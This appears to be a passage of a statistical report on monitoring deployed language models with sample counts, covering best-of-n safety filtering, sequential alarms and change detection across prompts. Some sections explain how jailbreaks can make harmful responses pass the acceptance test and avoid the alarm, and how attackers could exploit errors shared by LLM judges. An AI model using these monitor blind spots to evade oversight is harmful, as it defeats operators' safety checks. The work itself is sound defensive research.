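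### Choosing the best of many candidates

False acceptances can also increase under best-of-n sampling. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, studied this with a very small language model they had trained to write positive film reviews. They gave it the openings of IMDb reviews and used an existing sentiment classifier to decide which continuations were truly acceptable. They then trained a separate reward model on simulated choices between two responses, with a third option of rejecting both. Because of this third option, a score above zero means the reward model predicts that a response is good enough, rather than merely better than the alternative.

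The reward model approved 104 unacceptable responses with one response per prompt and 210 with the best of 32, even though the average quality of the chosen responses went up. The same overrating problem can make a larger n reduce performance on mathematics problems, and it is most severe on hard prompts, where almost all the candidates are bad.

Their remedy is to raise the passing score as the number of candidates grows. Let F(s) be the probability that one response to a hard prompt scores at most s. The best of n responses scores at most s with probability F(s)ⁿ, so they choose the threshold τ that satisfies

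F(τ)ⁿ = F(0).

With the adjusted threshold, the best of n responses to a hard prompt is no more likely to pass than a single response was at the original threshold of zero. For example, if 5% of responses to a hopeless prompt score above zero, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 will. The adjusted threshold reduces the chance that the best of the 20 passes to 5%, so the system abstains 95% of the time, which makes abstention a much clearer sign of trouble.

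Rho and Lee tested this by drawing up to 32 responses in two batches of 16, stopping after the first batch if its best response passed. False acceptances fell from 210 to 63. But the share of acceptable responses that the system approved also fell, from 95.4% to 65.7%, which is a high price for most services. (They describe a test set of 1,000 prompts, but their counts add up to 2,000, so the percentages are more reliable than the totals.)

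To set the thresholds, they needed a collection of hard prompts, which they found by a method close to the one this report is about. They drew 150 responses to each candidate prompt, and a prompt qualified as hard if the reward model approved at most one. With so few approvals, a binomial test at the 1% significance level rejects an acceptance rate of 5%. Because the count relied on the reward model's verdicts, it measured a rather than p. If the reward model often approved a prompt's bad responses, that prompt could not qualify, however hard it was.

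Wachi and colleagues tested a similar system on harmful requests. They took 714 prompts from three safety benchmarks and drew 256 responses to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, filtered the responses, and a reward model called Beaver ranked those that passed. A different classifier, from the HarmBench benchmark, determined which responses counted as unsafe. They call it "safety hacking" when the system selects an unsafe response that passed the filter.

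When the system drew one response per prompt, 9.1% of the responses it returned were unsafe. When it chose the best of 256 using the Beaver reward model, the figure was 13.4%. With the Skywork reward model it was 6.8%, although the sampled responses and the filter's decisions were the same. In 1.6% of cases, whichever reward model did the ranking, only unsafe responses passed the filter. The difference between the reward models came from how often an unsafe response outscored every safe one, which happened 11.7% of the time with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork.

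So drawing more responses caused the increase only because they were ranked. In a simulation where 1% of responses were unsafe but passed the filter, and the reward model made large errors on them, choosing the highest-scoring of 8,192 returned an unsafe response 99.96% of the time. Picking at random among the responses that passed kept the rate near its starting level of about 2%. Returning the first response that passes is equivalent to picking at random, so it avoids this amplification. A system that does this still returns some unsafe responses that the filter misses, and it would lose its advantage if an operator kept drawing after the first acceptance to find a better answer.

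### When bad responses pass the test

So far f has been the same for every prompt, but in practice it varies, and a jailbreak may raise it. Suppose an attack lowers p from 0.8 to 0.05 and also makes the harmful responses look innocent, so that f rises from 0.05 to 0.9. The acceptance rate is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9 ≈ 0.91, and the mean count is 1.1. That is lower than the 1.23 for an ordinary prompt, yet about 94% of the accepted responses are harmful. The main weakness of sampling cost as a warning signal is that the count does not rise when a prompt's bad responses pass the test.

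In the experiment by Wachi and colleagues, for example, Llama Guard passed about 83% of the responses to a separate set of prompts from the same benchmarks. An operator watching the number of draws would have seen most of these harmful requests end after one, including many with proper refusals and some with unsafe responses.

Adding more judges may not solve the problem, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar examined how eight language models judged answers to MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Of 11,015 wrong answers, a third passed at least six of the eight judges. A randomly chosen judge passed 50.7% of wrong answers and 93.1% of right ones, so the mean count could vary only between about 1.1 and 2.0. A majority vote over nine calls to randomly chosen judges raised the acceptance of wrong answers slightly, to 53.4%, although on GPQA the same vote cut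 it by a quarter. An attacker would look for errors that the judges share, because voting reinforces those while removing errors on which the judges disagree.

These judges evaluated mathematics and science, and safety judges may share more or fewer errors. Either way, an operator can't find this kind of failure by counting draws. Finding it requires a separate check, such as having people or a slower, more accurate judge review a random sample of the responses that passed, including those that passed on the first draw.

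## Sequential tests on a single prompt

An operator who wants to use the sample count as an alarm has to decide how many rejections should trigger it. Each draw's result is available before the next draw, so the decision to raise the alarm can come partway through. Statisticians call this a sequential test. The examples below use the same two prompts as before, an ordinary one with p = 0.8 and a bad one with p = 0.05.

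### An alarm after m straight rejections

The simplest rule raises an alarm if the first m draws all fail, which happens with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. With m = 3, this is the earlier three-failure rule, with a false-alarm rate of 0.8% and a power of 86%. An operator who wants a false-alarm rate of at most α on ordinary prompts needs 0.2ᵐ ≤ α, or

m ≥ ln α / ln 0.2.

For α = 1%, three rejections are enough. For one in a million, it takes nine, and the power drops to 63%.

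The rule needs no draws beyond those that rejection sampling already makes. It has the same error rates as a test that always makes three draws and raises an alarm if all three fail, because once a draw passes, the remaining draws cannot change the verdict. Coad (2020), in *Topics in the Design of Experiments*, calls this a curtailed test. His example is an inspector who condemns a batch of goods if a sample of m items contains r defective ones. The inspector can stop at the r-th defective item, because checking the rest of the sample would not change the verdict.

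Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the draws are independent. For a given prompt they are, even if an attacker wrote it, because the attacker's prompt determines p(x) but the software makes each draw with fresh random numbers that the attacker does not control. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) makes the same assumption when it calculates how risk builds up as someone repeats a request. Draws from successive prompts are not independent, since an attacker whose first attempt fails will change the second. Redraws at temperature zero are not independent either, because they usually return the same text. If one ordinary prompt in five got an unacceptable response at that setting, the rule would flag about 20% of ordinary prompts instead of 0.8%.

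All of these tests depend on the observed acceptance rate, which can differ from p if the acceptance test makes errors. If it wrongly passes 5% of bad responses, the bad prompt's acceptance rate rises from 0.05 to almost 0.10, and the power of the three-rejection rule falls from 86% to 74%. The rest of this section assumes that the acceptance test makes no errors.

### Wald's test

The three-rejection rule misses a bad prompt if the first draw happens to pass. Wald (1945) introduced the sequential probability ratio test in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. This test can still flag the prompt after an early pass because it weighs acceptances against rejections.

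After each draw, the system computes a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far if p = 0.05 divided by their probability if p = 0.8. A rejection multiplies the ratio by 0.95/0.2 = 4.75, and an acceptance multiplies it by 0.05/0.8 = 1/16. In natural logarithms, each rejection adds 1.56 and each acceptance subtracts 2.77.

The operator sets two error targets: α for alarms on ordinary prompts and β for missed bad ones. The system raises an alarm when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, clears the prompt when it falls to β/(1 − α), and otherwise draws again. With α = 1% and β = 5%, the thresholds are 95 and 0.051, or 4.55 and −2.99 in logarithms. Writing R for a rejection and A for an acceptance, some typical runs look like this:

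| Results so far | Log-likelihood ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| R R R | 4.67 | Alarm |
| A | −2.77 | Draw again |
| A A | −5.55 | Clear |
| R A | −1.21 | Draw again |
| R A A | −3.99 | Clear |
| R R A R R R | 5.02 | Alarm |

So Wald's test also raises an alarm after three straight rejections, but one acceptance is not quite enough for it to clear a prompt.

Coad's notes show where the thresholds come from. Let B be the upper threshold. Every run of results that ends in an alarm is at least B times as probable for a bad prompt as for an ordinary one. Summing over all such runs shows that the power, 1 − β, is at least B times the false-alarm rate, which is therefore at most (1 − β)/B. A similar argument gives a bound for the lower threshold. If the ratio always landed exactly on a threshold when the test stopped, these bounds would be equalities, and solving them gives Wald's formulas.

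In practice the ratio jumps past the threshold, here to 107 instead of 95. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, point out that Wald's thresholds therefore guarantee only that the two error rates add up to no more than α + β. The test does much better in this example, with a false-alarm rate of 0.88% on ordinary prompts and a miss rate of 0.84% on bad ones. An operator who needs a separate guarantee for each rate can use 1/α and β as the thresholds, which are 100 and 0.05 here. Three straight rejections still trigger the alarm with these thresholds.

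Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with error rates this low needs fewer draws on average, whether the prompt is ordinary or bad. This test averages 2.6 draws for an ordinary prompt and 3.5 for a bad one. The theorem covers only the two values of p that the operator specified. At p = 0.36, the upward and downward steps cancel on average, and the test takes about five draws and raises an alarm a little under half the time.

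*ConSol* (2025) applies Wald's test to a language model's repeated answers to the same reasoning question. The null hypothesis is that the two most common answers are equally likely, and sampling stops once one is clearly ahead. The work does not concern safety and involves no attacker or acceptance test, but the statistical problem is nearly the same.

### What the first acceptance hides

Ordinary rejection sampling stops at the first acceptance, which loses information. One bad prompt in twenty passes on the first draw, so a rule that clears a prompt at its first acceptance can have a power of at most 95%. The three-rejection rule also clears bad prompts that pass on the second or third draw, so its power is only 86%.

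The table compares it with three tests that can continue sampling after an acceptance. One is a curtailed test that raises an alarm if four of five draws fail. The other two are versions of Wald's test, one with the targets above and one with the target for misses raised from 5% to 7%.

| Rule | False alarms, p = 0.8 | Power, p = 0.05 | Mean draws, p = 0.8 | Mean draws, p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
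| Three straight rejections | 0.80% | 85.7% | 1.24 | 2.85 |
| Wald's test, 1% and 7% | 0.86% | 94.7% | 1.57 | 3.21 |
| Four rejections in five draws | 0.67% | 97.7% | 2.49 | 4.16 |
| Wald's test, 1% and 5% | 0.88% | 99.2% | 2.61 | 3.47 |

The looser target greatly reduces the number of samples needed. It raises the lower threshold just enough that the test clears a prompt immediately if the first response is accepted, as happens with most ordinary prompts. If the first response is rejected, more than one later response must be accepted before the test clears the prompt.

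Suppose a million prompts include a thousand attacks, all with p = 0.05. Moving from the three-rejection rule to the looser version of Wald's test takes about 330,000 extra draws and catches about 90 more attacks. Tightening the target from 7% to 5% takes another million draws and catches about 45 more. For most services, the looser version looks like the better tradeoff.

The system can still send the user the first acceptable response immediately and make the extra draws in the background. It should use those draws only for the test, not to look for a higher-scoring response. If the alarm comes after the response has been sent, the system can no longer withhold it, but the operator can still review the conversation.

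### Evidence that stays valid at any stopping time

Wald's test works if the operator follows its stopping rule. But operators may want to look at the evidence whenever they like, stop early when the servers are busy, or keep sampling because a case looks odd. With an ordinary significance test, that freedom can push the false-alarm rate well above its intended level. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated studies of an effect that did not exist, checking the data up to 100 times and stopping as soon as the p-value fell below 5%. This produced a false positive in 37.6% of the studies, compared with 2.2% for a method based on e-values.

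An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. It is like the payout on a one-dollar bet that would be fair or unfavorable to the bettor if the null hypothesis were true. A bettor who keeps reinvesting the winnings and becomes rich has good reason to doubt the null hypothesis.

Here the null hypothesis is that p is at least 0.8. Start at 1, multiply by 4.75 after each rejection and by 0.0625 after each acceptance, and call the running product M. These are the same factors as in Wald's likelihood ratio. The average factor for one draw is

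4.75(1 − p) + 0.0625p = 4.75 − 4.6875p.

This equals 1 at p = 0.8 and is lower for any higher p. So M cannot grow on average for any prompt in the null hypothesis, and the operator doesn't need to know the exact p of an ordinary prompt.

Ville's inequality then limits the chance of a false alarm at any time:

P(M ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

To see why, suppose α = 1% and the operator stops as soon as M reaches 100. No draw increases M on average, so the average of M when sampling ends is at most 1. M is at least 100 in every case that raises an alarm, so if more than 1% of cases raised one, the average would exceed 1. The bound holds however long the operator samples and whatever the reason for stopping.

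M reaches 107 after three straight rejections, so this version raises an alarm at the same point as the others. If the operator never stopped sampling, the false-alarm rate at p = 0.8 would be 0.89%, which is below 1% because M overshoots 100. Fischer and Ramdas have a method that enlarges the factors to use the rest of the 1%, but here only 0.11 percentage points are left.

The proof still holds if p changes from draw to draw. Even if the system pastes each failed response back into the prompt, the e-value remains valid as long as each draw's chance of acceptance, given the earlier draws, is at least 0.8.

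An e-value that always equals 1 is valid but never raises an alarm, so validity alone does not make an e-value useful. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) shows that a likelihood ratio reaches a threshold b after about (ln b)/μ observations, where μ is the average growth of its logarithm per observation. For a prompt with p = 0.05, μ is 1.34, so the formula gives about 3.4 draws to reach 100, compared with an exact average of 3.5.

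The likelihood ratio can shrink if the alternative is wrong. A prompt with p = 0.5 is much worse than ordinary, but the logarithm of the likelihood ratio falls by 0.61 per draw on average because the alternative assumes p = 0.05. The logarithm rises on average only if p is below 0.36.

An e-value that bets less aggressively can detect such prompts. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments*, use one for drug trials, where a regulator wants evidence that a drug's success rate beats a baseline. Treating a rejection as a "success" and 0.2 as the baseline, their formula multiplies M by

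e/(1 + 0.2(e − 1)) ≈ 2.02

after a rejection and by about 0.74 after an acceptance, where e is the base of natural logarithms. This version needs seven straight rejections to reach 100, but it grows on average for any p below 0.70.

An operator can get most of both benefits by running the two side by side and averaging their e-values, since Polson and colleagues prove that an average of valid e-values is valid. The average reaches 58 after three straight rejections and 263 after four, so it needs one extra draw in the clearest cases. Taking the larger of the two would not be valid, because someone who bets on heads in one account and tails in another always doubles the money in one of them, even if the coin is fair.

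### What that freedom costs in power

A test that allows the operator to stop at any time usually has less power than one with a fixed number of observations. *Anytime Validity is Free* (Koning and van Meer, 2025) gives the example of 100 normally distributed observations with a mean of 0.3 standard deviations. A standard test detects that the mean is above zero 91% of the time. The sequential likelihood-ratio test does so 79% of the time even if the true mean is specified in advance, and 47% if the mean has to be estimated as the observations arrive.

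Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, found an even bigger gap in a similar problem, where the fixed-sample test had a power of 0.90 and a representative e-value method had 0.44. In these comparisons, the sequential test stops at the planned sample size. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) also finds that its sequential test has less power at a fixed sample size of 2,676, with 0.73 against 0.95 for the fixed-sample test. But when the sequential test can stop early or continue past that point, it needs fewer observations on average and misses fewer real effects than the fixed-sample test.

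The same loss appears on a single prompt when the system is limited to five draws. The likelihood-ratio e-value can reach 100 within five draws only if the first three are all rejected, so its power is 86%. A rule that raises an alarm on at least four rejections in five draws has a power of 98% and a lower false-alarm rate. This rule does better because it is designed for the five-draw limit, while part of the e-value's false-alarm allowance is reserved for draws that will never happen.

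Koning and van Meer show how to avoid the loss when the maximum number of observations is known. After each observation, they calculate the probability that the fixed-sample test will reject the null hypothesis, assuming it is true. For the four-in-five rule and p = 0.8, this probability starts at 0.7% and rises to 2.7%, 10%, 36% and 100% over four straight rejections. The operator can check it at any time without affecting the final verdict.

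An operator can also use the result of an unfinished test. If the servers become busy after three rejections, the operator can stop the test and use 36% as the significance level of a follow-up test, perhaps with a slower judge. Koning and van Meer prove that this keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below the original 0.7%.

Holmes and Walker use the same probability to stop early, raising an alarm once it passes a threshold set by simulation. In the comparison above, their test had a power of 0.91, with a maximum sample size about 2% larger than the fixed sample size. A practical system caps the number of samples it draws for a single prompt, so a test built around that cap is the better choice. The case for e-values is stronger when monitoring has no natural end, as when an operator watches for a change across a stream of prompts.

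### Two meanings of "false alarm"

So far, a false alarm has meant an alarm on a prompt that the model usually answers acceptably. Wald's thresholds and Ville's inequality limit how often that happens. An operator probably cares more about alarms on harmless prompts, some of which have a low p(x). For example, the model might respond acceptably to a badly worded question, or a sincere one on a sensitive subject, only 30% of the time. An alarm on such a prompt is statistically correct, since p(x) is well below 0.8, even though the user has done nothing wrong.

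The guarantee also does not cover harmful prompts with a high p(x). *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) finds that harmful responses to many harmful requests are rare but possible. The null hypothesis is true for these prompts, so a valid test will seldom flag them.

To see how much the difficult harmless prompts matter, suppose that p varies among harmless prompts according to a Beta(4,1) distribution. Its density is 4p³ for p between 0 and 1, and its mean is 0.8. About 6% of harmless prompts then have p below 0.5, and 0.8% have p below 0.3. These figures are an illustration, not a measurement. The share of harmless prompts that fail m times in a row is

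∫₀¹ (1 − p)ᵐ · 4p³ dp = 24 / ((m + 1)(m + 2)(m + 3)(m + 4)).

With m = 3, the false-alarm rate among harmless prompts is 2.9%, compared with 0.8% if every harmless prompt had p = 0.8. With m = 10, the rate is 0.1%, compared with one in ten million. The operator would have trouble noticing this difference by looking at average counts, since the mean number of draws rises only from 1.25 to 1.33.

Waiting for more rejections helps much less than the simpler calculation suggests. If every harmless prompt had p = 0.8, each extra rejection would cut the false-alarm rate to a fifth. With the Beta distribution, the fourth rejection halves it and the eleventh cuts it by only about a quarter, because the remaining harmless prompts are mostly difficult ones. Their average p is 0.5 after three rejections and 0.27 after ten.

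Wald's test does worse on these prompts than the three-rejection rule because it keeps sampling after an acceptance. With the 1% and 5% targets, it flags a harmless prompt with p = 0.3 about 62% of the time, compared with 34% for the three-rejection rule. Its false-alarm rate over the whole Beta distribution is 4.4%. Wald's test therefore detects more attacks partly by flagging more users who ask difficult questions.

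An operator who knew how p varied among harmless prompts could build that variation into the null hypothesis. The e-value would then compare the probability of the results for an attack with their probability for a randomly chosen harmless prompt. After m straight rejections it equals

0.95ᵐ · (m + 1)(m + 2)(m + 3)(m + 4) / 24,

which is 97 after five and 154 after six. An alarm at 100 therefore takes six straight rejections instead of three, and the power falls from 86% to 74%.

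This guarantee applies to harmless prompts on average. Polson and colleagues note that validity for a mixture of cases is weaker than validity for each one. A harmless prompt with p = 0.3 would still trigger the six-rejection alarm 12% of the time, so people who regularly ask about sensitive subjects would get far more than their share of false alarms. The guarantee also depends on using the right distribution, which can change when the service's users change.

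### When attacks are rare

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. In the earlier example with a thousand attacks in a million prompts, the three-rejection rule flagged about 857 attacks and about 8,000 ordinary prompts, so only about 10% of its alarms were for real attacks.

The 0.8% is the share of ordinary prompts that trigger an alarm, and the 10% is the share of alarms that are attacks. Patra and Jha warn against a similar confusion in science, where many people read a p-value as the probability that a hypothesis is true.

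The next table repeats the calculation for longer runs of rejections and for the Beta distribution.

| Straight rejections | Power against attacks | Alarms that are right, harmless prompts all at p = 0.8 | Alarms that are right, harmless prompts vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 10% | 3% |
| 5 | 77% | 71% | 9% |
| 10 | 60% | 99.98% | 37% |
| 20 | 36% | practically 100% | 79% |

With the Beta distribution, most alarms are still false after ten rejections, and 40% of the attacks have already escaped detection. If all harmless prompts were alike, waiting for ten rejections would solve the false-alarm problem with a moderate loss of power.

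How many false alarms an operator should accept depends on what happens after an alarm. Sending a response to a second judge takes few resources, so an alarm that is right 3% of the time may be worth having. Suspending an account requires much stronger evidence. In the standard formula, given by Polson and colleagues, the best threshold on the likelihood ratio is the odds against an attack multiplied by the loss from a false alarm and divided by the loss from a missed attack.

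If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 999/10 ≈ 100. Reaching it takes three straight rejections if all harmless prompts have p = 0.8, and six if p follows the Beta distribution. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 999, which takes five straight rejections if all harmless prompts have p = 0.8. With the Beta distribution it takes thirteen, and nearly half of the attacks would produce an acceptable response before then.

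## Detecting a change across many prompts

The tests in the previous section check whether one prompt is abnormal. An operator of a whole service also needs to know whether the traffic or the model has changed, and when. The change may come at any time or never, and detecting it takes evidence from many prompts. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that operators should monitor deployed language models by scoring each interaction and raising an alarm when the scores become abnormal and stay that way. The sample count could serve as that score.

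### How often a false alarm may happen

On an endless stream, almost any alarm with a fixed threshold will eventually go off by chance, so operators usually limit how often this happens. One measure of this is the average run length, the expected number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) explains that statisticians prefer this measure because the probability of a false alarm is not well defined when the time of the change is unknown.

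The examples below use an average run length of 10,000 prompts, which is short for a large service. At a million prompts a day, it would produce about a hundred false alarms a day. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, warns of a similar problem in monitoring text token by token. Limiting false alarms to 1% of clean 120-token documents requires a false-alarm rate of about one in 10,000 per token.

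### Page's CUSUM

The statistician E. S. Page published the standard method, CUSUM (for "cumulative sum"), in 1954. Suppose an operator records only whether the first draw for each prompt passes. Normally 95% do, and the operator wants to detect a fall to 85%. CUSUM works as follows:

1. Start a running sum at zero.
2. After each prompt, add the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the new behaviour and the old. A failed first draw adds ln(0.15/0.05) = 1.10, and a passed one adds ln(0.85/0.95) = −0.11.
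3. If the sum is below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold.

Without the third step, months of normal traffic would push the sum so far down that a real problem would take a very long time to bring it back up. In this example a threshold of about 5.8 gives an average run length of 10,000. An alarm might develop like this:

| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
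|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draw | pass | fail | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Sum | 0 | 1.10 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 1.97 | 3.07 | 2.96 | 4.06 | 5.16 | 6.26 |

The sum also gives a rough date for the change. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) runs CUSUM along the tokens of a single prompt to find adversarial text at its end, and uses the last reset before the alarm as the estimated starting point. An operator running CUSUM across prompts could estimate the date of a change the same way and compare it with a log of software releases.

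### How long detection takes

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, worked out how quickly any method can react. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, he judged each method by its average delay in the worst case, and showed that CUSUM approaches the best possible delay as the average run length grows. That delay is about

ln(average run length) / D,

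where D is the KL divergence of the new behaviour from the old. Like the earlier estimate for a single prompt, the formula divides the evidence needed by the average evidence per observation. For a fall from 95% to 85%,

D = 0.85 · ln(0.85/0.95) + 0.15 · ln(0.15/0.05) ≈ 0.070.

Since ln(10,000) is 9.21, the delay is about 131 prompts.

The formula is accurate only for very long run lengths and overstates the delay at moderate ones. A fuller calculation for the CUSUM above gives about 75 prompts. In *E-detectors*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) simulated a rate that rose from 0.5 to 0.6, with an average run length of 500. The best CUSUM took 91 observations to detect the rise in the worst case, while the formula gives 309.

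The formula is still useful for comparing designs, and it shows that an alarm can be both quick and rarely false. For a service with a million prompts a day, one false alarm a month means an average run length of 30 million prompts. This is 3,000 times the earlier run length, but the delay the formula gives rises only from 131 prompts to 245.

The tradeoff is worse when observations are scarce. *KAISEN* (2026) used CUSUM to monitor clinical risk models in 48 runs, each with an artificial change. Doubling the alarm threshold raised the average run length from 10 time windows to 52, but it also reduced the number of changes detected from 41 to 38 and raised the mean delay from 1.46 windows to 2.87. During that delay, a degraded model scored about 3,400 patients instead of 1,800. The delays exclude runs with no detection, so they understate the drawback of the higher threshold.

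### Rare attacks disappear in the average

A fall from 95% to 85% is a large change. Suppose instead that 1% of the prompts become attacks with p = 0.05, while the rest keep p = 0.95. First-draw acceptance falls only to 94.1%, D is 0.00081, and the formula gives a delay of over 11,000 prompts. The best possible delay must be shorter, because an alarm that went off at random once in 10,000 prompts, ignoring the data, would take only 10,000 on average. The fuller calculation gives about 1,850 prompts, during which the service receives 18 or 19 attacks.

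Suppose the monitor flags prompts by the three-rejection rule and runs CUSUM on the flags. The rule flags an ordinary prompt with probability 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, and an attack with probability 0.86, as before. When the attacks begin, the share of flagged prompts rises from 0.0125% to 0.87%. D is now 0.028, and the formula gives a delay of about 325 prompts.

The operator doesn't need CUSUM in this case. An alarm that goes off at the first prompt with four straight rejections has an average run length of 160,000 prompts and detects the attacks after about 123. This works because the attacks make three straight rejections 70 times as common. They raise the share of rejected first draws by less than a fifth, so they barely show up in an average over all prompts.

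Itkin proves more generally that a monitor running CUSUM on any score other than the log-likelihood ratio has a delay that exceeds the minimum by a factor equal to the information in the data divided by the information the score retains. Itkin applies this to detecting where a language model's text starts to contain made-up claims, with an average run length of 100 tokens. The theoretical minimum delay was 1.3 tokens. The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens on the cases they caught, and 56 to 66 when the average included the misses. The learned score retained less than a quarter of the available information.

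### When harmless prompts vary

The result of 325 prompts assumes that every harmless prompt has p = 0.95. The next table compares three services in which p averages 0.95 across harmless prompts, so first-draw acceptance is the same in each. In the second, p follows a Beta(19,1) distribution, which puts nearly all prompts close to the average. In the third, one harmless prompt in a hundred is difficult.

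| Harmless prompts | Share with three straight rejections | Delay by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| All have p = 0.95 | 1 in 8,000 | 325 |
| Beta(19,1) | 1 in 1,540 | 580 |
| 1% have p = 0.3, the rest about 0.957 | 1 in 285 | 1,450 |

Counting long runs is still faster than averaging, which by the same formula takes over 11,000 prompts in all three services. But a single long run is no longer enough to raise an alarm. In the third service, four straight rejections happen on about one harmless prompt in 415, so the monitor has to accumulate evidence across prompts. Flagging a prompt only after ten straight rejections reduces the delay from 1,450 prompts to about 680, even though it misses 40% of the individual attacks.

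An operator who is wrong about how p varies across harmless prompts will have a worse problem. Suppose the operator assumes p = 0.95 for every harmless prompt and sets the CUSUM threshold slightly above what one flagged prompt adds. The alarm goes off whenever two flagged prompts arrive within about 490 prompts of each other. If the assumption is right, the average run length is about 140,000 prompts. It is about 7,200 for the Beta distribution and about 630 for the service with 1% difficult prompts.

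### E-detectors

Shin and colleagues designed e-detectors for cases where the normal behaviour is only partly known. The operator states an upper limit, such as "at most 0.1% of harmless prompts have three rejections in a row," and the guarantee holds for any behaviour within that limit.

The method builds on e-values. In the betting picture from the previous section, the bettor now receives a new dollar before every prompt and stakes everything they have. If M is the bettor's wealth, each prompt changes it to

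L · (M + 1),

where L is the payout per dollar and averages at most 1 under normal behaviour. After n normal prompts the bettor has received n dollars and made no profit on average, so M also averages at most n. An alarm at M = 10,000 therefore has an average run length of at least 10,000.

For a ceiling of 0.1% and the attack described above, L is 9.56 for a flagged prompt and 0.991 for any other. While no prompts are flagged, M settles near 116. One flagged prompt raises it to about 1,100, and it then falls slowly. If the attacks produce a flagged prompt about once in every 108, M has fallen to about 500 when the second arrives and raises it to 4,900. M then falls to 2,000 before the third raises it to 19,000 and triggers the alarm, after about 325 prompts.

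As with the single-prompt e-values, the chance of a flag can vary from one prompt to the next as long as it stays within the ceiling. The first two services in the table meet this condition, but the third, where the rate is 0.35%, does not. A higher ceiling would cover the third service but slow down detection.

Shin and colleagues demonstrated the method on the wins and losses of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. They assumed only that, before any improvement, the team had at most a 49% chance of winning each game, regardless of the opponent or injuries. The method raised an alarm in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James rejoined the team. In their simulations, an e-detector given only a range for the new rate detected the change about as fast as a CUSUM given the exact rate.

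### Limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm

Some operators may want a stricter guarantee, such as a 5% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) presents a monitor with this guarantee for models that predict probabilities. The monitor checks their calibration, meaning how well the predicted probabilities match what happens.

After each outcome, the monitor records the total probability the model had assigned to outcomes at or below it. For a well-calibrated model, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The monitor then ranks each new value among the earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so a bet on any group of ranks is fair. The monitor bets on the ranks that have been common so far, and its winnings grow if the values have shifted. This method detects only changes, so a model that is always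 wrong in the same way causes no alarm.

The wealth follows almost the same recursion as the e-detector, but the bettor receives less new money each time, with 1/(t(t + 1)) of a dollar arriving before observation t. These amounts add up to one dollar over an endless stream, so by Ville's inequality the chance that the wealth ever reaches $20 is at most 5%.

But shrinking the stakes makes late changes take longer to detect. A bet that starts after a million prompts begins with about a trillionth of a dollar. If an operator used these stakes to look for the fall from 95% to 85%, the formula would give a delay of about 435 prompts for a change after a million prompts, compared with 131 for an average run length of 10,000. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, prove that even when the stakes shrink more slowly, the extra evidence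 needed grows with the logarithm of the time of the change.

Farran tested the monitor on 10,000 synthetic data streams for each of three kinds of change, with 2,500 observations before the change and 2,500 after. It raised a false alarm in 3.8% of streams, within its 5% limit, and detected the change in all the others. The mean delay was 77 observations for an abrupt change, 189 for a gradual one, and 1,919 for one that spread to more of the inputs in stages.

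An older detector, ADWIN, did better on every measure. It raised false alarms in 0.9% of streams, and its mean delays were 27, 27 and 115. That low false-alarm rate isn't guaranteed for longer streams, but an operator might reasonably prefer ADWIN on these results. Four of the other six detectors raised false alarms in about 90% of streams or more, including Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, at 99.6%. Farran ran all the competing detectors with their software library's default settings, so these high rates mostly reflect thresholds that weren't set for the data.

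These experiments used numerical predictions from a small neural network. To apply the method to sample counts, an operator would need a model that predicts p(x) from the prompt, and would record where each actual count fell in the predicted distribution. A wave of harmless but difficult prompts would cause no alarm, provided the model predicted that they would be difficult. A jailbreak that looked easy but took twenty draws would count as evidence. The monitor would still have the weaknesses Farran lists. It also reacts to improvements, needs stable conditions before the change, and becomes slow after a long quiet period because its bets reflect years of old data.

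### Harmless changes that look like attacks

All these methods detect changes, but most changes in a live service are probably innocent. Xie lists new kinds of prompts, new users and model updates among the causes, along with adversarial use.

Daily cycles are the easiest to foresee. Suppose first-draw acceptance drops to 93% every night because users in another country are awake. The CUSUM in the first example, tuned to detect a fall from 95% to 85%, would have an average run length of about 1,200 prompts at that rate instead of 10,000. An operator could keep a separate baseline for each hour of the week, or use an e-detector with its ceiling set for the worst normal hour, though this would make the detector less sensitive at other times. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) cautions that when observations are not independent and identically distributed, the average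 run length can be a poor summary of the risk of false alarms. As an alternative, it describes limiting the chance of a false alarm within any time window of a given length. For a service with a nightly cycle, the window could be one night.

A model update is easier to handle because the operator knows its date. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (van Meer and Koning, 2025) presents a test for a similar situation in economics, where a policy starts on a known day. The test ranks each new observation among those from before the change, and the analyst can check the result at any time. In the paper's simulations, strong dependence between neighbouring observations distorted the error rates, and grouping observations into blocks reduced the distortion. For a chatbot, each block might cover one day.

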